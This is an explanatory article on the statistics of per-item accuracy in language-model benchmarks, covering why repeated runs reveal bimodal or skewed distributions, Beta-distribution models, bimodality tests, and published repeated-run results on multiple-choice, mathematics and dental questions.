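# Bimodal and Negatively Skewed Per-Item Accuracy in Language-Model Evaluations

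## What per-item accuracy is and how it becomes a single score

Per-item accuracy is the probability that a given language model answers a given test question correctly in one attempt. Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right. That percentage is the mean of the per-item accuracies, and very different sets of per-item accuracies can have the same mean.

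When a model answers the same questions many times, it often gets a large share of them right every time and another large share wrong every time, with fewer in between. The distribution of per-item accuracy is then bimodal, meaning it has two peaks. If the model scores well overall, the always-right peak is larger and the other questions form a tail towards zero, so the distribution is also negatively skewed.

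Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 ten-option questions to a small version of Meta's Llama 3, ten times each. The model scored 37.0%. It got 524 questions right all ten times, 906 wrong all ten times, and the remaining 570 (28.5%) right only some of the time.

### From a question to a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. One item in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the states apart. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) shows how an evaluator presents it: a line of introduction, the question, the options A to D, and an instruction to state the answer in set wording. A grader then compares the letter in the reply with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

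A short program can grade multiple-choice items, and it can grade programming tasks by running the model's code against a set of tests. Free-form answers need judgement, so evaluators often have a second language model grade them using a written marking scheme. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends checking such a grader against human marks on a sample of answers. The Network calls one attempt at an item a trial, but the more common term is a run, meaning one independent attempt by one model at one item.

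Runs of the same item can end differently because the model samples its answers. It writes a reply in small pieces, roughly words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, the software nearly always draws the most likely piece. Raising the temperature makes it draw less likely pieces more often. One early difference can change the rest of the answer. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, gives the example of a model that, for the same task, writes a program that passes every test in one run and a program that fails in the next.

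Replies still vary somewhat at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the most likely piece, which should make every reply identical. According to the Network's guide, one cause is the way a provider processes requests in batches. Meincke and colleagues asked all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times each at temperature zero, and the two OpenAI models they tested still failed to answer many of them consistently.

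The mark from a run is therefore like the toss of a weighted coin. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, build a statistical model of benchmarking on this idea: item *i* has its own probability *p_i* of a correct answer, and each run of the item is a separate toss with that probability. Nobody can observe *p_i* directly. An evaluator estimates it from *K* runs, and the benchmark score averages the estimates over all *n* items:

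estimated *p_i* = (correct runs of item *i*) ÷ *K*

mean accuracy = (sum of the *n* estimates) ÷ *n*

The probability *p_i* depends on the model, the item and the settings. Rewording the prompt can be enough to change it. When Meincke and colleagues replaced a polite request with an order, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These were among the most extreme differences across the 198 questions. Overall accuracy was almost the same with both wordings.

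Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly, and observes that people interpret such a score as a measure of a hidden ability, such as reasoning. Whether that interpretation is justified is a separate question. Even for those 500 questions, a score of 86% doesn't show how accuracy varies from one question to another. The model might answer 430 of them correctly every time and the other 70 never, or it might have an 86% chance of answering each one correctly.

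### Ten items, ten runs

Suppose that Model A attempts ten items ten times each, and that the grader records these invented marks:

| Item | Run 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Per-item accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
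| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| **Correct** | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | **Mean 0.70** |

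Each item's row gives one per-item accuracy. Item 6 has nine ones in ten runs, so its estimate is 0.9. The ten estimates add up to 7.0, so the mean accuracy is 0.70. Each column is one pass through the benchmark, and the bottom row shows its score. These ten scores are between 60% and 80%, and they also average 70%.

Items 1 to 5 are ceiling items because the model got them right in all ten runs, and items 9 and 10 are floor items because it got them wrong in all ten. The labels are based only on these runs, so *p_i* may not be exactly 1 or 0. An item with a true *p_i* of 0.9 still has a 35% chance of being answered correctly in all ten runs.

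Model B attempts the same items:

| Item | Run 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Per-item accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
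| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Correct** | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **Mean 0.70** |

Again, 70 of the 100 marks are ones, so a leaderboard would show 70% for both models. But Model B has no ceiling or floor items, so a user could not safely rely on it for any of the questions.

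Real benchmarks contain milder versions of this contrast. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, and the questions differed more from one another. The table problems therefore resemble Model A's results more closely, though the figures pool several models.

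### Two peaks and a long tail

A histogram turns a list of per-item accuracies into a shape. In the sketches below, each mark stands for one item.

```
Per-item      Bimodal,      Negatively skewed,    Bimodal and
accuracy      symmetric     one peak              negatively skewed

0.8 to 1.0    ########      ##########            ############
0.6 to 0.8    ##            ######                ##
0.4 to 0.6    #             ###                   #
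0.2 to 0.4    ##            #                     ##
0.0 to 0.2    ########      #                     ####
```

A bimodal distribution has two separate peaks, here near 0 and near 1. In a negatively skewed, or left-skewed, distribution, most items sit at the high end and a long tail stretches towards low values. The name refers to the direction of the tail, not to where most items are. The tail pulls the mean down, so Model A has a mean of 0.70 although its median is 0.95. A distribution can have either property without the other, but it tends to have both when a model has a high score and a group of items it consistently fails. "Polarised" is a looser term for any distribution in which most items lie near 0 or 1 and few lie in the middle.

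Papers apply terms such as "bimodal" to different kinds of object. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each of 118 rules, describes accuracy per rule as strongly bimodal. Across its 30 models, however, an average of 18.8% of rules lay at the extremes (at most 10% or at least 90% correct), while 31.2% lay between 40% and 60%, a range of the same total width. Accuracy per rule clustered near the top of the scale for the strongest models and near the bottom for the weakest, so much of the apparent bimodality seems to come from plotting strong and weak models together.

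### One model many times, or many models once

The phrase "item-level accuracy" causes the same confusion because it has two meanings in the literature. It can mean the share of one model's runs on an item that are correct, as in Zhang and colleagues, who ran each item 50 times, and Cacioli, who ran each ten times. It can also mean the share of models that get the item right, usually with one run per model.

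*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark on the traditional Chinese fortune-telling system Bazi, measures per-item accuracy across models. All six models answered 1,118 questions (44.86%) correctly and none answered 204 (8.19%) correctly, a distribution the paper calls bimodal. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) defines an item's difficulty for one model as the fraction of the other models that answer it correctly. The study has four models, so that fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Some papers combine accuracy across models with accuracy across repeated runs of the same model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, counts 25 grammar items that were answered correctly in fewer than 5% of "model-runs". That group would include both an item that one model in thirty always gets right and an item that every model gets right once in thirty tries.

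The main subject here is the first quantity, one model's accuracy over repeated runs, because only that describes how dependable a particular model is on a particular question. The share of models that answer correctly cannot replace it. If three of six models always get an item right and the other three always get it wrong, the share is one half, yet no model has a *p_i* near one half. Six models that each have a *p_i* of one half would give the same share on average. Agreement among models is also ambiguous. If six models each have a *p_i* of 0.8 and their runs are independent, all six will be right on 26% of such items, which will then look like items that every model always gets right.

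Which items are hard also varies by model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the correlation between two models' item-by-item results ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That is good enough for a coarse measure of difficulty, as the paper says, but too weak to predict what a specific model will do on a specific item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items and found that models with similar scores can succeed on different items. Zhang and colleagues object to difficulty ratings from a pool of models because a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

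Data from many models are still valuable for finding faulty questions and comparing benchmarks, but they are scarcer than they should be. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard their item-level records after computing the total. The paper's repository holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, but such a collection yields *p_i* only where it contains repeated runs of the same model on the same item.

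### What a single run cannot show

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that most papers on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, compute a score from one run per task. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of research and development in computer science, also runs each of its 12 agents once per task. One obvious reason is that a single attempt at a long task can be expensive.

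One run per item gives a usable estimate of the mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the score on an item as the item's own average, which is *p_i* when marks are 0 or 1, plus a random part that is zero on average. Over many items the random parts largely cancel, but the estimate is still rough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used.

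A single run of each item is not enough to estimate the distribution of *p_i*. If an evaluator picks an item at random and runs it once, the chance of a 1 is the average of all the *p_i*, which is the mean accuracy. A histogram of single-run marks therefore has a bar at 1 with an expected height equal to the mean, and the rest of the marks at 0, whatever the individual *p_i* are. In run 1, Models A and B each get seven ones and three zeros, so both histograms look completely polarised, even though none of Model B's items has an accuracy below 0.5. Running the models at temperature zero does not solve this problem because, as Miller points out, it can change the *p_i* themselves by rounding a probability above one half up to 1.

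A second run is enough to show a difference between the two models. Between runs 1 and 2, Model A's marks agree on all ten items, while Model B's differ on five. If the accuracies in the tables were the true ones, two runs would disagree on average on about 7% of items for Model A and 40% for Model B. More runs give finer estimates of each item's accuracy. Ten runs give estimates in steps of 0.1, and the Network's guide recommends routinely running several trials per item.

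Repeated runs can provide information about per-item accuracy even when the score barely changes. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system for fixing software bugs with a language model, solved between 17.33% and 18.67% of the same tasks in each of six runs, so its developers would have learned very little from a seventh score. But across the six runs, it solved 32.67% of the tasks at least once. That figure would have stayed near 18% if it had solved the same tasks every time, and would have reached about 70% if every task had the same 18% chance of being solved. The tasks must therefore have differed widely in *p_i*, and some must have had a *p_i* strictly between 0 and 1.

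## How to describe and test the shape of the accuracy distribution

Treating each run as a toss of a weighted coin explains why runs of a single item differ. To describe a whole benchmark, statisticians add a distribution of probabilities across items. Each item's probability of a correct run, *p_i*, is drawn from this distribution, and each of its *K* runs is a toss with that probability of heads. Given *p_i*, the number of correct runs follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count from 0 to *K*. An evaluator sees only the counts and has to estimate the distribution of *p_i* from them.

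### The Beta distribution

A common choice for the upper level is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, *a* and *b*. The height of the curve at an accuracy *x* is proportional to

*x*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1)

and the mean is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). When *a* is below 1, the first factor grows without limit as *x* approaches 0, so items pile up at the bottom. When *b* is below 1, they pile up at the top. The curve is therefore U-shaped if both parameters are below 1, and J-shaped, with one peak at one end, if only one of them is. If both are above 1 there is a single peak somewhere inside the range, and if both equal 1 the curve is flat.

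For a given mean, the sum *a* + *b* determines how polarised the items are:

variance of *p_i* = mean × (1 − mean) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)

As the sum shrinks towards 0, every item moves to 0 or 1. As it grows, all items gather at the mean.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates *a* and *b* by finding the pair that makes the observed counts of correct runs most likely. It uses them to predict pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs is correct, averaged over items. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies the same method to ten sampled answers for each of 1,400 questions, but centres the Beta for each question on a predicted success rate, so the Beta covers only the variation that the prediction missed.

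Some fitted distributions have only one peak. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted a Beta distribution to published pass@k curves for hard coding and mathematics tasks. In terms of success probability, the fits have *a* near 0.35 and *b* between 2 and 20, which gives a J shape with its peak at zero and a mean accuracy between roughly 2% and 15%. Levi also multiplies the curve by a constant below 1, which assumes that the model can never solve some of the items. These fits are indirect evidence about shape, because Levi shows that a model in which all items are equally hard but successive attempts are correlated also fits the same pass@k curves well. Choosing between the two models would require success counts for each item.

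### Wang's one-parameter version

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, proposes a version that needs nothing but the benchmark score. If *p* is the mean accuracy, set *a* = *p* and *b* = 1 − *p*. Both parameters are then below 1, so the curve is U-shaped at every score, and their sum is exactly 1. Putting these values into the standard formulas for a Beta distribution gives

variance = *ab* ÷ ((*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1)) = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 2

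skewness = 2(*b* − *a*)√(*a* + *b* + 1) ÷ ((*a* + *b* + 2)√(*ab*)) = 2√2 (1 − 2*p*) ÷ (3√(*p*(1 − *p*)))

Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. If a model's mean accuracy is *p*, a single mark of 0 or 1 on a randomly chosen item has variance *p*(1 − *p*). When half of that variance comes from differences between items and half from differences between runs of the same item, two runs of the same item disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the rate for a model with accuracy *p* on every item.

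For a model that scores 80%, the *p_i* have a variance of 0.08, a standard deviation of 0.28 and a skewness of −1.41. About 59% of the items have a *p_i* above 0.9, and 4% have one below 0.1. The remaining 37% lie in between, so the model can answer more than a third of a benchmark unreliably even when the distribution has two clear peaks.

To check the fit on real models, Wang grouped models by score, pooled the answers within each group, and compared the resulting accuracies per question with Beta curves. The fit looked good to the eye, with some qualifications. The best-fitting *a* + *b* tended to fall as accuracy rose, so stronger models were more polarised. Very weak models usually had one peak. A model that guesses among four options has a *p_i* of 0.25 on every item, so its distribution is a single spike. Distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, tended to be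 less polarised than others with the same score. Wang also suggests setting the accuracy of some items to exactly zero, because every model fails them.

Pooling matters more than these exceptions. Like the share of models that answer correctly, a pooled accuracy can be one half on an item that each model always gets right or always gets wrong. Averaging across models in this way can only reduce the spread, so individual models' accuracies may be more polarised than Wang's curves show.

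Two results from the previous section suggest this. For Cacioli's Llama 3 model, with a mean of 37% and ten runs, Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) predicts that 9.6% of questions will be right every time, 29.6% wrong every time and 60.8% mixed. The actual figures were 26.2%, 45.3% and 28.5%. Lowering *a* + *b* to 0.3 with the same mean gives much closer predictions of 22.8%, 47.7% and 29.5%. For SWE-agent, which solved about 18% of tasks per run, Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) predicts that 37% of tasks will be solved at least once in six runs, but the actual figure was 33%.

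Temperature is another reason not to rely on the mean alone. In Wang's comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A formula that depends only on the mean can't match the split at both temperatures. Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) is a sensible first guess when an evaluator has one run per item, but with repeated runs it is better to estimate both parameters.

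### How much skewness adds to the mean

The skewness of a Beta distribution has the same sign as *b* − *a*, and the mean exceeds one half exactly when *a* is larger than *b*, so the skew is negative whenever the score is above 50%. Under Wang's version, it is −0.38 at a score of 60%, −0.82 at 70%, −1.41 at 80% and −2.51 at 90%. Reporting that a model with a score of 90% has a negatively skewed distribution therefore adds very little information beyond the score.

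A distribution with a mean above 0.5 can still have positive skew. If nine items have an accuracy of 0.5 and a tenth has an accuracy of 1, the mean is 0.55 and the skew is positive. But accuracy can't exceed 1, so a high mean leaves much more room below it than above, which tends to make the skew negative.

If the mean is known, the size of the skew adds a little information about the distribution's shape. With a mean of 0.8, the skewness is −0.83 for Beta(8, 2), which has a single peak, −1.41 for Beta(0.8, 0.2), which is U-shaped, and −1.5 if every item's accuracy is exactly 0 or 1. But skewness is a poor guide to the number of peaks. Beta(8, 1) rises steadily to a single peak at 1, yet its skewness is −1.42, almost the same as for Beta(0.8, 0.2).

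### Sarle's bimodality coefficient

Researchers who want a number for "two peaks" often use the bimodality coefficient, usually credited to Warren Sarle:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and it is large when a few values lie very far out. When all the values fall at two points, kurtosis is as low as it can be for the distribution's skewness, and the coefficient is 1. A flat distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555, and by convention a higher value suggests two or more peaks. For the ten-item examples in the previous section, the formula gives 0.95 for Model A and 0.40 for Model B, correctly indicating two or more peaks for Model A but not for Model B.

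The bimodality coefficient can mistake skew for bimodality because skewness is in its numerator. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with four small datasets. The coefficient classified one of them as bimodal although it had a single peak and a heavy skew. That dataset also scored higher than a similar one with a second peak, because the second peak made the data less skewed. *Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure in a simulated sample of 10,000 values whose frequency was highest at one end and declined from there.

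Per-item accuracies of a good model are often skewed in just this way. The table applies the formulas to five Beta distributions:

| Distribution | Mean | Shape | Above 0.9 | Below 0.1 | Skewness | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | two peaks, at 0 and 1 | 59% | 4% | −1.41 | 0.80 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.80 | one peak, at 1 | 34% | 0% | −1.05 | 0.57 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | one peak, at 0.875 | 23% | 0% | −0.83 | 0.48 |
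| Beta(8, 1) | 0.89 | one peak, at 1 | 57% | 0% | −1.42 | 0.57 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | flat | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.56 |

Beta(8, 1) has a bimodality coefficient of 0.57, which is above the threshold of 0.555, although only 0.4% of its items have an accuracy below one half. A model with this distribution would make occasional errors on many questions. A model with a Beta(0.8, 0.2) distribution would also have a group of questions that it almost always gets wrong. A coefficient slightly above 0.555 isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

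### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test checks whether the data could have come from a distribution with one peak. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the test, and *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) explains the steps clearly. The test uses the cumulative curve, which shows the share of items with accuracy at or below each value *x*. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of that shape that stays closest to the data's curve, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. The test then compares this dip with the dips of many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is the hardest one-peaked case to tell from a two-peaked one. If the observed dip is larger than 95% of these, the test rejects a single peak.

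Freeman and Dale (2012) compared the two measures in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, and their results favoured the dip test overall. However, Pfister and colleagues point out that neither is reliable in every case and recommend using both. If the two measures disagree, the next step is to look at the histogram.

The dip test can miss a second peak when a strong model has few items with accuracy near 0. If every item's accuracy is exactly 0 or 1, the dip equals half the share of items in the smaller group. With 198 items, as in GPQA Diamond, the 5% cut-off is roughly 0.034, so even a model that always passes or always fails each question would need to fail about 7% of them before the test detected a second peak.

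The other difficulty has the opposite effect and makes the test reject a single peak too readily. The test is designed for continuous measurements, but ten runs give only eleven possible estimates, so the cumulative curve rises in steps that a smooth curve can't follow. If items are spread evenly over the eleven values, the dip is about 0.045 however many items there are. With 1,000 items the cut-off is about 0.015, so the test rejects a single peak even though the distribution is flat. Large samples make this worse because, as *Z-Dip* explains, the cut-off shrinks and tiny departures become significant. *Z-Dip* expresses the dip in standard deviations from its average for flat data, which makes samples of different sizes easier to compare but doesn't remove the steps.

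An evaluator can account for the staircase by drawing *p_i* values from a one-peaked distribution, tossing *K* coins for each, and comparing the observed dip with the dips of these simulated benchmarks. A simpler alternative is the distance from unimodality, one of the measures that *Quantifying Polarization* reviews. It is the largest rise from one bar of a histogram to the next, moving outwards from the tallest bar. It is 0 if the bars never rise again, and at most 0.5. Model A scores 0.2, because the bar at zero contains two of its ten items and the bar next to it is empty. Small samples can produce such rises by chance, so this measure also needs a comparison with simulated data.

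### How the number of runs changes the picture

Whether an item counts as a ceiling item depends on how many runs there were. An item with a *p_i* of 0.74 will be correct in all of ten runs about 5% of the time, so ten correct runs out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any *p_i* above about 0.74. Fifty correct runs out of fifty raise that limit to about 0.94. For floor items, ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a *p_i* of up to 0.26, and fifty failures in fifty runs with a *p_i* of up to 0.06.

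The shares of floor and ceiling items change too, even when nothing about the model does. For a model whose accuracies follow Beta(0.8, 0.2), the expected results are:

| Runs per item | Right every time | Wrong every time | Mixed | Lowest *p_i* compatible with "right every time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 61% | 6% | 33% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 54% | 3% | 43% | 0.74 |
| 50 | 39% | 1% | 60% | 0.94 |
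| 100 | 34% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.97 |

Under a Beta distribution, the ceiling share would keep falling towards zero with more runs, because no item has an accuracy of exactly 1. If a real model's ceiling share levelled off above zero, that would be evidence of answers that never vary. Wang had about 1,000 answers per model to each question of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Even the weak models solved most of their hard questions occasionally, but many of those questions would have been floor items after only ten runs. Comparing one model's ceiling share after five runs with another's after fifty is therefore meaningless unless the evaluator first cuts both to the same number of runs.

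The limit of 0.74 may also be too low for a particular item, because it ignores the rest of the benchmark. If the accuracies follow Beta(0.8, 0.2), most items that are correct in all ten runs have accuracies near 1, and an eleventh run will be correct 98% of the time. The 98% figure depends on the assumed distribution, whereas the limit of 0.74 needs no assumption about the other items.

Few runs also exaggerate the spread between items. The estimates vary because the *p_i* differ and because each estimate contains coin-toss noise. Wang gives a correction:

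variance of *p_i* ≈ variance of the estimates − (average of estimate × (1 − estimate)) ÷ (*K* − 1)

For Model A, the correction lowers the variance only from 0.176 to 0.172, which is 82% of the total and corresponds to an *a* + *b* of about 0.22. Model B's estimates have a variance of 0.012, and subtracting the correction of 0.022 leaves a negative number, so the marks give no evidence that its items differ in difficulty. All ten could have a *p_i* of 0.7. Adding items does not remove the error caused by omitting the correction. When Wang estimated the variance of the difference between two models from five answers per question, that error was about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

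### The DiagnosticIQ claim

The maintenance benchmark paper *DiagnosticIQ* describes its accuracy distribution as strongly bimodal and supports this with Sarle's coefficient. Each accuracy is calculated across about 45 different questions for one rule, not repeated runs of one item, and the researchers set the temperature to 0. A rule with an accuracy of 0.5 could be a mix of questions the model always gets right and questions it always gets wrong.

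Even for rules, the evidence for two peaks is weak. The average coefficient across 30 models is 0.439, below both the threshold of 0.555 and the value for a flat distribution. According to the paper, the top two models exceed the threshold, but it reports 0.586 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.547 for Qwen3.6-35B, so only Gemini does. A skewed distribution with one peak can easily score about that high, as Beta(8, 1) shows. The paper also calls the strong models' distributions right-skewed and the weak models' left-skewed, which is the reverse of the usual convention.

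The data show that rules differ in difficulty. The accuracies of a typical model's rules have a standard deviation of 0.222, compared with about 0.07 if every question were equally hard. That is a ratio of about three, though *DiagnosticIQ* describes it as an order of magnitude. The paper also counts the rules with an accuracy of at least 0.9 and finds a median of 10.2 times as many as equal difficulty would produce. This comparison assumes that rules don't differ in difficulty, so any real spread would create an excess, yet the paper presents it as a control for such differences. For example, a Beta(2.5, 1.7) distribution has one peak, a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.22. It puts about 7% of rules above 0.9, whereas 45 tosses of a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads would almost never give more than 90% heads. The Beta distribution's bimodality coefficient is 0.48, slightly higher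 than the benchmark's average.

The paper's average intraclass correlation of 0.896, which seems to support extreme polarisation, doesn't agree with the standard deviation between rules. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in marks that lies between rules. For a model that scores 75%, the total variance of a mark is 0.1875, and a standard deviation of 0.222 between rules accounts for 0.049 of it, or about a quarter. The error may have come from dividing instead by the variance between rules plus the sampling variance of a 45-question average, which gives a figure near 0.9. With a quarter of the variance between rules, a Beta distribution has an *a* + *b* of about 3, far from the values below 1 that would pile the rules up at both ends.

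## What repeated runs of the same questions show

Published results from repeated runs cover multiple-choice tests, mathematics, clinical questions and simulated office work. Some of the per-item accuracy distributions have two sharp peaks. Others have a single peak with a tail, or have most items in the middle.

### Small models on multiple-choice questions

The clearest case of two peaks is Cacioli's experiment, which used 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Four small models, two from Meta's Llama series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series, answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, starting a new conversation each time. Cacioli gives floor and ceiling counts for the older model of each pair:

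| Model | Mean | Wrong all ten times | Mixed | Right all ten times | Share of variance between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 906 (45.3%) | 570 (28.5%) | 524 (26.2%) | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.9% | 953 (47.7%) | 284 (14.2%) | 763 (38.2%) | 89% |

The last column is the intraclass correlation, which for a Beta distribution equals 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1). As with Llama 3, the one-parameter formula Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) predicts far too many mixed questions for Qwen 2.5. It predicts that only about 22% are always wrong and 14% always right. Choosing *a* + *b* to match the intraclass correlation gives a sum of 0.12, which predicts 47.7% always wrong, 14.6% mixed and 37.6% always right, all within one percentage point of the actual figures. Among the newer models, the share of variance between questions is lower than for these two in Llama 3.1 (74%) and higher in Qwen 3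 (96%).

Both distributions in the table are bimodal, but neither is negatively skewed. Both models score below 50%, so the larger peak is at zero and the tail extends towards higher accuracy. The peak at zero may be somewhat overstated, because it probably includes some questions that the model would occasionally get right. A model that guesses evenly among ten options has a 35% chance of being wrong ten times in a row.

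### An upper limit on the middle for GPT-5 models

Small models might be unusually erratic or unusually stubborn, so it helps to have data on stronger ones. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, wanted to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first looked for benchmarks on which these models still gave varied results. They drew 30 random items from each of eleven candidates and ran every item ten times on each model. They then counted the items on which at least one model had an accuracy between 0.1 and 0.9. With ten runs, that range includes every result except all wrong and all right. The screening of one candidate did not finish, and the other ten gave these counts:

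| Benchmark | Subject | Items mixed for at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| SuperGPQA hard | knowledge | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| GPQA Diamond | knowledge | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| SuperGPQA | knowledge | 13 of 30 (43.3%) |
| OlympiadBench, text only | mathematics | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| OlymMATH | mathematics | 16 of 30 (53.3%) |
| Omni-MATH hard | mathematics | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
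| IFEval++ | following instructions | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| IFEval | following instructions | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| IFBench | following instructions | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |

These counts combine three models and include every item that was mixed for at least one of them, so no single model can have more mixed items than the table shows. On MMLU-Pro, each model was therefore either always right or always wrong on at least 28 of the 30 items.

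A high count is weaker evidence about a single model. The 21 mixed items in Omni-MATH hard, a set of olympiad problems, could all be mixed for the same model, or each of the three models could have a different seven. The model with the most mixed items must have had at least seven, which is 23% of the sample.

The table also doesn't separate questions the model always got right from those it always got wrong, so it can't show two peaks. A model that got 28 questions right every time would look the same as one that got 14 right every time and 14 wrong every time. With only 30 items, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 1% to 22% for MMLU-Pro, 12% to 46% for GPQA Diamond, and 51% to 85% for Omni-MATH hard. The difference between MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH hard is far too large to be chance, but the order of the benchmarks in between is uncertain.

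### Dental questions asked up to thirty times

Clinical researchers have a practical reason to repeat questions, since a dentist who consults a chatbot sees only one of its possible answers. Morales Morillo, Iturralde Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, put 30 short open questions about orthodontic X-rays to ChatGPT-4, 30 times each. Two experts marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a third settled disagreements. The study counts only fully correct answers, but its table of marks also shows what happens if partly correct answers count:

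| Answers that count | Mean | Questions never right | Sometimes right | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct only | 34.1% | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Fully or partly correct | 75.2% | 4 | 8 | 18 |

Both distributions are bimodal, but the direction of the skew in this study depends on whether partly correct answers count as correct, even though the 900 answers are the same. Four of the questions that ChatGPT-4 never got fully right were marked "partly correct" all 30 times, so counting those answers as correct moves the four questions from 0% to 100% accuracy.

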